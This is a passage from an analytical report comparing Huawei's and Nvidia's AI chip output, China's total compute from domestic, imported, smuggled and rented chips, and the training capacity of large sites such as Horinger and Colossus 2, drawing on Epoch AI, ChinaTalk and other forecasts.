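SMIC's financial results are less informative about accelerator production than they seem. Its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter, as James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, but that figure includes all its older processes. Revenue reached another record in the third quarter. In explaining the growth in AI-related demand, Zhao cited power-management, specialty memory and controller chips as examples, according to Ma (2026) in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as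 domestic chip substitution accelerates*. AI servers use many of these chips, but SMIC can make them without its 7 nm lines.

### Why the limit moves towards chip performance

To see what Huawei could sustain, Epoch AI also models its output using only Chinese HBM. In that scenario, Huawei would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much. The table splits Nvidia's lead into differences in the amount of usable HBM and in computing power per gigabyte of HBM.

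| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Arithmetic per GB | 2.7× | 9× |
| **Total arithmetic** | **about 200×** | **about 100×** |
| Bandwidth per GB | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| **Total bandwidth** | **71×** | **32×** |

The HBM shortage accounts for about four-fifths of the arithmetic gap in 2026, measured on a logarithmic scale, but only about half by 2028. Its share falls because CXMT makes much more HBM and because Nvidia moves to Rubin Ultra, which does far more arithmetic than any Ascend.

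Part of this change comes from choices about memory rather than chip speed. The 960DT has 288 GB, three times as much as the 96 GB version of the 950DT, but only twice the FP8 throughput, so it will do a third less arithmetic per gigabyte. Epoch AI also assumes Rubin Ultra has 256 GB. If Nvidia used the 1 TB it first announced, the chip would do a quarter as much arithmetic per gigabyte, and Nvidia could make fewer chips from the same memory supply. Huawei could put less memory on each chip too, but it would then need more logic dies, and SMIC's capacity could become the limit again.

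Chinese HBM production should keep growing after 2028. In an optimistic case for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Counting bandwidth instead of arithmetic

Huawei's output is larger relative to Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth than by arithmetic. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei produces 1.4% as much bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, compared with about 0.5% and 1% as much arithmetic. Its full 2026 mix, including foreign memory and the 950PR, has the bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s, which is about 5.5% of Nvidia's total, compared with 4% by arithmetic.

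The choice of measure matters even more for the chips China has imported. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million H20s. These amount to only 224,000 H100e in arithmetic throughput, but they have as much memory bandwidth as 1.8 million H100s. A national total in H100e therefore understates how many users China's models could serve.

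### Other Chinese designers

Epoch AI assumes in its model that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI compute. If so, the other designers together will make about 220,000 H100e in 2026, and China as a whole about 1.1 million.

Few public unit counts are available to check this against. According to The Standard, Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller designer, doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 units, partly by diverting chips it had meant to use itself. ByteDance buys even more from Cambricon, and most from Huawei. These sales show that large customers will buy whatever chips they can get, but the unit counts cannot be converted into H100e without knowing each chip's throughput.

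The other designers face the same memory shortage. Cambricon has raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20% to 30% within two months. Epoch AI expects these designers' share of CXMT's HBM to grow as Huawei's falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. An increase in Cambricon's output would therefore partly reduce Huawei's output of Ascend chips.

### Domestic chips as a share of China's compute

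Chinese companies also use foreign chips that they import, smuggle or rent in other countries. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated their total computing power from all sources, including Chinese chips, at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Legal imports made up about 460,000 and smuggled chips about 450,000. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, rented computing was more than a third of the total, which leaves at most about a third for Chinese chips.

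A companion article by ChinaTalk reached the same 2.8 million by estimating how much computing Chinese AI services and training runs need. The match is weaker support than it seems because the result depends heavily on one assumption. The article estimates a need for about 558,000 H100e, then assumes that this is only 20% of all the chips China has. Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million. The 558,000 already includes an allowance for idle time, so the method may count some idle time twice.

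The Institute for Progress published a higher estimate in October. It puts China's computing capacity at 4.6 million H100e now and 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews. Rented foreign computing makes up 1 million of the current total and smuggled chips about a fifth, according to Hindustan Times. Subtracting both, along with ChinaTalk's figure for legal imports, leaves about 2.2 million H100e, or a little under half, for Chinese chips.

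Production figures lead to a similar estimate. Shipments of Huawei's Ascend chips total about 1.6 million H100e over three years, based on Patel and colleagues' figures for 2024 and 2025 and Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. If Huawei makes 80% of the domestic total, all Chinese designers together account for about 2 million H100e over the same period.

The Institute for Progress expected US-designed chips to provide 65% of China's compute in 2027. That leaves about 3.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e) for other chips, presumably nearly all Chinese. Domestic supply would grow, but its share would fall to about a third because rented computing was expected to reach 2.8 million H100e. The US restricted such rentals a month after the forecast. If they stay at 1 million H100e instead, Chinese chips would provide about 44% of a smaller total.

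Smuggled and rented chips are the hardest to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Customs records offer some support, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100e for rented computing, and the upper end is larger than most estimates of China's total.

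Chinese industry figures are given in EFLOPS rather than H100e. The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur expect China to have 2,576.5 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing power" in 2026, 88% more than in 2025, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. That would be 2.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, or 1.3 million if it refers to FP8.

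In its latest model, from November, ChinaTalk estimates that rented compute makes up about a fifth of China's total. Counting only compute suitable for training the most advanced models raises the rented share to a third, or about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, because rented chips are in much larger clusters than domestic ones.

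## How large a domestic training cluster can be

A national total in H100e includes chips in many buildings, most of them busy with other work. A training run can use only the chips in one cluster, or in a few closely linked ones. Rearranging the earlier formula for training time gives the number it needs:

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{training operations}}{\text{peak throughput} \times \text{MFU} \times \text{productive time} \times \text{seconds}}$$

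Take a run of 10^26 operations, ten times the size of LongCat-2.0, on Ascend 950DTs in FP8. With 30% MFU, 75% productive time and 90 days (7.78 million seconds), that gives

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{15} \times 0.30 \times 0.75 \times 7.78 \times 10^{6}} \approx 57{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

The table uses the same assumptions for other chips and formats.

| Chip and format | Peak (PFLOPS) | Chips for 10^26 | Chips for 10^27 |
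|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT, FP8 | 1.0 | 57,000 | 570,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, 16-bit | 0.55 | 104,000 | 1,040,000 |
| Ascend 910C, 16-bit | 0.75 | 76,000 | 760,000 |
| Nvidia B300, FP8 | 4.5 | 12,700 | 127,000 |
| Nvidia B300, 16-bit | 2.25 | 25,400 | 254,000 |

Assuming that both clusters are equally efficient favors Huawei. If the Nvidia cluster reaches 40% MFU and makes progress 90% of the time, it needs only 7,900 B300s for the FP8 run, so each one replaces about seven 950DTs. The 950DT rows assume that all 36 cores are enabled. With the 28-core version, the FP8 run needs about 71,000 chips.

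The efficiency assumptions matter more than the choice of number format. For 10^26 operations on 950DTs in FP8:

| MFU | Productive time | Days | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 90 | 36,000 |
| 30% | 75% | 180 | 29,000 |
| 30% | 75% | 90 | 57,000 |
| 30% | 40% | 90 | 107,000 |
| 15% | 75% | 90 | 114,000 |
| 15% | 40% | 90 | 214,000 |

The 15% rows deserve attention because Pangu Ultra MoE's published throughput implies that MFU under the simple formula. Going from 10^26 to 10^27 would probably take more than ten times as many chips. If productive time fell from 75% to 40% as the cluster grew, the larger run would need 1.07 million 950DTs instead of 570,000.

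A run of 10^26 operations would be the largest known on Chinese chips, but American laboratories have already done larger ones. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. A run that size would take 286,000 of Huawei's 950DTs, roughly nine-tenths of the number it should make in 2026. Laboratories no longer publish figures for their newest models, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If that trend has continued since Grok 4, the largest runs are now around 3.5 × 10^27 operations, which would take two million 950DTs.

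### Horinger and the satellite method

Huawei owns a campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, it holds about 81,000 H100e and has 170 MW of IT power (the power available to servers and networking equipment). One building was running by June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August. Epoch AI expects a fourth around 22 December, bringing the total to 104,000 H100e, and a fifth in February 2028, bringing it to 141,000.

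Nobody outside Huawei has published a count of the chips. Epoch AI works it out from the heat they produce, in a procedure that Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes:

1. Analysts count the cooling units in satellite images and measure their fans. A model fitted to hundreds of commercial cooling products converts these measurements into cooling capacity.
2. They divide the capacity by an allowance for heat from other equipment, which gives the IT power.
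3. They infer the type of chip from records of who owns which chips, allowing about three months between sale and installation.
4. They divide the IT power by what one chip draws, including its share of the server and network, and multiply the number of chips by their peak throughput.

The satellite images also help to date each building's opening, because spinning fans leave coloured smears and working cooling towers sometimes give off visible vapour. At one Horinger building, the analysts also noted cars parked outside.

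The power estimates seem fairly accurate. Epoch AI finds that 80% of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, although a cooling unit's real capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that at Horinger, Epoch AI could also check its cooling figure of 286 MW for four buildings against a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators.

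The number of chips is much less certain. Epoch AI infers about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, but the type of chip can't be identified from the fans that cool it. A building can also run its fans while half its racks are empty. Epoch AI allows for this by assuming that 76% of the rack space is in use, which is the reported average for the wider Horinger New Area, not for Huawei's buildings. The published cost of $6.4 billion adds no independent evidence, because Epoch AI applies the same cost per gigawatt to every site.

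With those reservations, the campus's training capacity is easy to calculate. Epoch AI converts the 910C by its 16-bit speed, so 81,000 H100e means 81,000 times the H100's 0.989 PFLOPS, or 8.0 × 10^19 operations per second:

$$8.0 \times 10^{19} \times 0.30 \times 0.75 \times 7.78 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{26}$$

In 90 days, the whole campus could perform about 14 times the computation used to train LongCat-2.0, or a little over a quarter of that used to train Grok 4. Allowing for Epoch AI's usual error in estimating power, the campus's total would be between 1.0 and 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

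That is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Horinger is one of Huawei's three main cloud hubs, so other customers presumably use many of its chips. The buildings are in separate zones, and no public information shows whether a single training network connects them.

The projected growth to 141,000 H100e understates what the fifth building would add. Epoch AI assumes that it will hold about 76,000 950DTs, equivalent to about 37,000 H100e, but unlike the 910Cs, those chips can train in FP8. If the older buildings used 16-bit precision and the new one used FP8, the campus could do about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, more than twice today's figure. Training one model across two kinds of chip would be awkward, so two separate runs are more likely.

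### Colossus 2, Wuhu and other large sites

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest known AI data centre and belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated that it had about 440,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or 1.1 million H100e, by June 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, which is consistent with the 1.1 million figure. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million H100e, which lowers Horinger to 5.5%.

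The table estimates what each site could train in 90 days at 30% MFU and 75% productive time, if all its chips worked on one model.

| Site | H100e now | Projected H100e | Operations in 90 days, now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 141,000 (early 2028) | 1.4 × 10^26 (16-bit) |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 123,000 | 388,000 (Q3 2027) | 2.1 × 10^26 (16-bit) |
| Huawei Wuhu | no estimate | 151,000 (December 2027) | – |
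| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,824,000 (Q1 2027) | 5.1 × 10^27 (FP8) |

Measured in H100e, Colossus 2 is 18 times as large as Horinger. For training, the ratio is about 36 to 1, because Blackwell chips can use FP8 while the 910C is limited to its 16-bit speed. Colossus 2 also has several users (Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI itself), so its figure is an upper limit too.

The lag in time is shorter than the ratio might suggest. Epoch AI has tracked the largest known site since August 2024, when Google's data centre at Papillion, Nebraska, held the record with about 80,000 H100e. Horinger reached that level two years later. Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's in FP8, but a company can match the size of a site by buying more chips, even if each one is slower. The lag between sites could still grow, because the record has doubled every seven months. Wuhu's projected 151,000 H100e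 at the end of 2027 would be about three years behind.

Horinger may not be China's largest domestic site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100e at a campus run by the data-centre company VNET, also in Inner Mongolia. The evidence about the hardware is weaker than for Horinger. Epoch AI estimates that the chips are 910Cs and calls ByteDance's involvement speculative, so the site could hold different chips. VNET describes the campus as handling training.

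The projection for that site also shows why it is risky to forecast chip counts from buildings. Growing from 123,000 to 388,000 H100e would take another 350,000 910Cs. That is about four-fifths of Huawei's estimated 910C output for 2026, after which the foreign memory for them should run out. Using 950DTs instead would take around 510,000. The buildings may well be ready by late 2027, but to fill them Huawei would have to send an implausible share of its chips to one customer.

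The Paper's *华为发布全球首个3D数据中心* (2026) describes a building at Huawei's own campus in Wuhu, in the eastern province of Anhui, with cooling on the lowest level, computing equipment above it, power supplies on the third level and batteries on the roof. Huawei intends the design for clusters of more than 100,000 Ascend accelerators. 許's *華為全球首創「3D數據中心」 可支援超十萬卡昇騰超節點集群建設* reports that factory-made parts cut construction time from 18–24 months to nine.

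A finished building still has to be filled with chips. Epoch AI estimates that a building at Wuhu takes about 550 days to become fully operational. Its projection of 151,000 H100e, reported by Xataka, would require roughly 290,000 950DTs or half as many 960DTs. Zhou Yuefeng, who heads Huawei's cloud business, told The Paper that chip supply was tight and that Huawei could not meet some of the demand.

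TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) reports that Z.ai, the laboratory also known as Zhipu, has partly opened a site meant for training its leading models and also runs several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. At Horinger's power per chip, one gigawatt could supply 475,000 to 665,000 Ascends, depending on whether the gigawatt includes cooling. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reports that Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips to all its customers in 2025, and concludes that China can build such a data center much faster than it can fill it with chips.

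The server maker Sugon has built a larger cluster, at least by number of cards. Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* (2026) describes the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, completed in July, as China's first domestically developed cluster of 100,000 cards. It fits in a hall of 2,000 square metres. The newspaper doesn't give the throughput per card, so the system's computing power can't be compared with Horinger's, and its designers also built it for high-precision scientific work. The cloud company JD Cloud and the chip designer Moore Threads have announced plans for another cluster of 100,000 chips, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026).

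### The argument that domestic clusters will stay behind

The pessimistic argument is that several disadvantages compound. A Huawei chip does much less training than an Nvidia chip, so matching an Nvidia cluster takes many more of them, yet Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The larger cluster also loses more of its time to communication and failures, and Chinese companies need the same chips to serve their users. Epoch AI makes most of this argument, and there is a reasonable objection to each part.

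The low throughput of each chip would matter less if China concentrated its supply in one very large cluster and accepted having few others. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 57,000 950DTs, less than a fifth of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects in 2026. All 320,000 together could do 5.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, slightly more than Grok 4 needed. All the Ascends that Huawei makes this year, including the 950PRs, could do about 2.2 × 10^27. That is less than half of what Colossus 2 could do under the same assumptions, and using them all this way would leave Huawei's other customers with nothing.

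Longer runs help in the same limited way. Training for 180 days instead of 90 halves the number of chips needed. But the extra three months make the model older when it is released, and American laboratories can train for longer too. At the recent pace, the largest American site also doubles in about 180 days.

Sparse models are a better answer, and Chinese laboratories already rely on them. Training LongCat-2.0 took about a thirty-third of the arithmetic needed for a dense model of the same size, in which every token uses every parameter. With a budget of 10^26 operations, a laboratory could train a model with 150 billion active parameters on 110 trillion tokens, three times as many of each as LongCat had. American laboratories can use the same technique, so it makes a domestic cluster more useful without changing the ratio much. Sparsity may favour Huawei slightly, because sparse models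 need a lot of memory relative to their arithmetic, and the 950DT is closer to the B300 in memory than in throughput.

Patel and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that SMIC used only a small share of its advanced capacity for Ascend dies, because phone processors made better business sense. They thought this could change quickly. In principle, China could make fewer phone processors and use the capacity to make Ascend dies for a training cluster. That would ease a shortage of logic dies but not a shortage of memory.

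China's electricity supply is an advantage, but chip production is the main constraint on cluster size. Horinger provides about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power and Colossus 2 about 1,180, so a Chinese site needs roughly 2.5 times as much power for the same computing. These ratios depend largely on Epoch AI's assumptions about which chips the sites use. Matching Colossus 2 with Horinger's mix of chips would take about 3.1 GW, which China could plausibly supply. It would also take 1.9 million 910Cs, and Huawei made only 800,000 Ascend chips of all types in 2025.

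The losses at scale are harder to judge. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes a comment that the system's reliability was unclear and that this matters most for giant training systems. Meituan's run on more than 50,000 devices has since partly resolved that concern. Reliability remains uncertain for clusters two to ten times as large, and nobody has published a run of that size on Chinese chips. Developers could reduce the risk by splitting a run between buildings that exchange gradients less often, though this would somewhat slow training or reduce model quality.

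Inference may be training's biggest competitor for chips. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that China processes about 500 trillion tokens a day. If the average token uses 20 billion active parameters, at two operations per parameter, inference takes 2 × 10^25 operations a day, and five days of it equal a training run of 10^26 operations. The real figure could be lower because models often reuse stored results for repeated input. But inference uses a smaller share of a chip's peak performance than training does, so it needs more chips to do the same number of operations in the same time.

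DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, TechNode (2026) reports. In 90 days these could do 2.8 × 10^26 operations of FP8 training, twice what Horinger can do now, but DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them. The laboratory Moonshot has also reserved computing power for serving users. It stopped taking new subscribers after it released Kimi K3 so that it could keep its computing power for existing ones, according to Tom's Hardware.

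Laboratories can ease the competition between training and inference for chips by dividing the work between chip types. They could process prompts on Ascend 950PRs, generate answers on imported H20s and keep the Ascend 950DTs for training. But laboratories with enough Nvidia chips tend to train on those and use their Ascends for inference, so there can be enough domestic chips for a very large training cluster long before anyone connects them into one.

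Renting abroad has been the easiest way around all of these limits. King notes that before November 2026, nothing capped how much computing power a Chinese customer could rent through the cloud, even on chips that the US would not let it import. The new rule's licensing threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s per data centre. At Nvidia's usual efficiency, that many chips could perform about 4 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, less than half of what LongCat-2.0 required. If the US enforces the rule well, laboratories that would have rented will have a stronger reason to build a domestic cluster, but the rule will not increase the supply of chips available to them.

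### What forecasters predicted

Huawei made the most ambitious prediction. At its September 2025 conference, Xu announced the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, which would join 64 SuperPoDs and more than 520,000 950DTs. Convequity's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data* translates Huawei's claim that the cluster would have 2.5 times the scale and 1.3 times the power of xAI's first Colossus, then the world's largest cluster. Tom's Hardware gives its planned throughput as 524 EFLOPS in FP8. Under the assumptions above, it could do 9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, making it the first domestic cluster to come near 10^27.

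No full Atlas 950 SuperCluster has appeared in public. It would need more 950DTs than Huawei is likely to have made by the end of 2026, and the largest Atlas 950 systems known have about 1,000 chips each. *Huawei замахнулась на ИИ-кластеры в пять раз крупнее Colossus Илона Маска* reports that Huawei is deploying a cluster of 256,000 chips, with a million as a later goal. Even the 256,000-chip cluster would be a large step up, able to perform about 4.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The title's comparison with Colossus, which puts Huawei's planned clusters at five times its size, is now out of date. TechRadar's *Huawei throws massive 1-million NPU gauntlet at Nvidia and AMD* warned at the time that Colossus 2 would almost certainly surpass Huawei's plans, and Colossus 2 now has more than five times the SuperCluster's intended throughput. Huawei has done better on chip design, bringing the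 960DT forward by three quarters.

Epoch AI expects the gap to last until at least 2030. Its record on American sites is good so far. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and it has reached 1.475 million. The same article suggested that the largest training run could use about 2.5 million H100e by late 2027. Matching that would take nearly five million 950DTs, before any allowance for lower efficiency. Epoch AI's projections for Chinese sites are newer and less tested, and the one for VNET's campus looks too high given Epoch AI's own estimates of chip supply.

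In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman predicted for Epoch AI that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, but would accept the extra cost of Chinese ones when they had no alternative. That has held up well. Meituan trained a large model on domestic chips, while DeepSeek is still reserving its biggest planned order for inference.

The Council on Foreign Relations is more pessimistic about Huawei. It argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave the company below half of Nvidia's output. This fits its other figures if the increase starts from the 800,000 chips made in 2025. The resulting 80 million chips would be 20 times the Council's 2027 forecast for Huawei, or about 40% of Nvidia's output. The Council also warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make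 at home until 2028 or 2029, and could let it build some of the world's largest data centres. Exports on that scale have not happened. ITPro's *Huawei is positioning itself as a viable alternative* (2026) reported in the autumn that no new advanced Nvidia or AMD chips were reaching China.

Jensen Huang thinks American policymakers underestimate Huawei. His argument is more about whole systems and developers' habits than the size of any one cluster. He has called a shift of Chinese AI to Huawei's chips a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Huang is hardly neutral, since Nvidia would profit from looser export rules, but the shift is happening. DeepSeek's order is evidence of a shift in inference, but it is little evidence of one in pre-training.

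*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, concentrates China's chips more than any other forecast does. In the scenario, China's government directs most new chips to a single site beside the Tianwan nuclear power station from 2026, and the country still trails the United States. There is no visible sign of this concentration, as the large Chinese sites known in late 2026 belong to separate and often competing companies.

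Critics complained that the scenario's compute forecast largely ignored Chinese chip production. In *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, one of the scenario's authors replied that China would remain significantly behind in 2027, because CloudMatrix was about half as cost-efficient as American companies' hardware and those companies were investing four to five times as much. These figures imply an eight- to tenfold gap in the computing power each side can buy. The gap in domestic chips is much wider, about 26-fold in 2026, because a memory shortage keeps Chinese companies from buying as many Ascends as they would like. The same author gave China a "very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030, if it masters EUV lithography while American companies run short of power.
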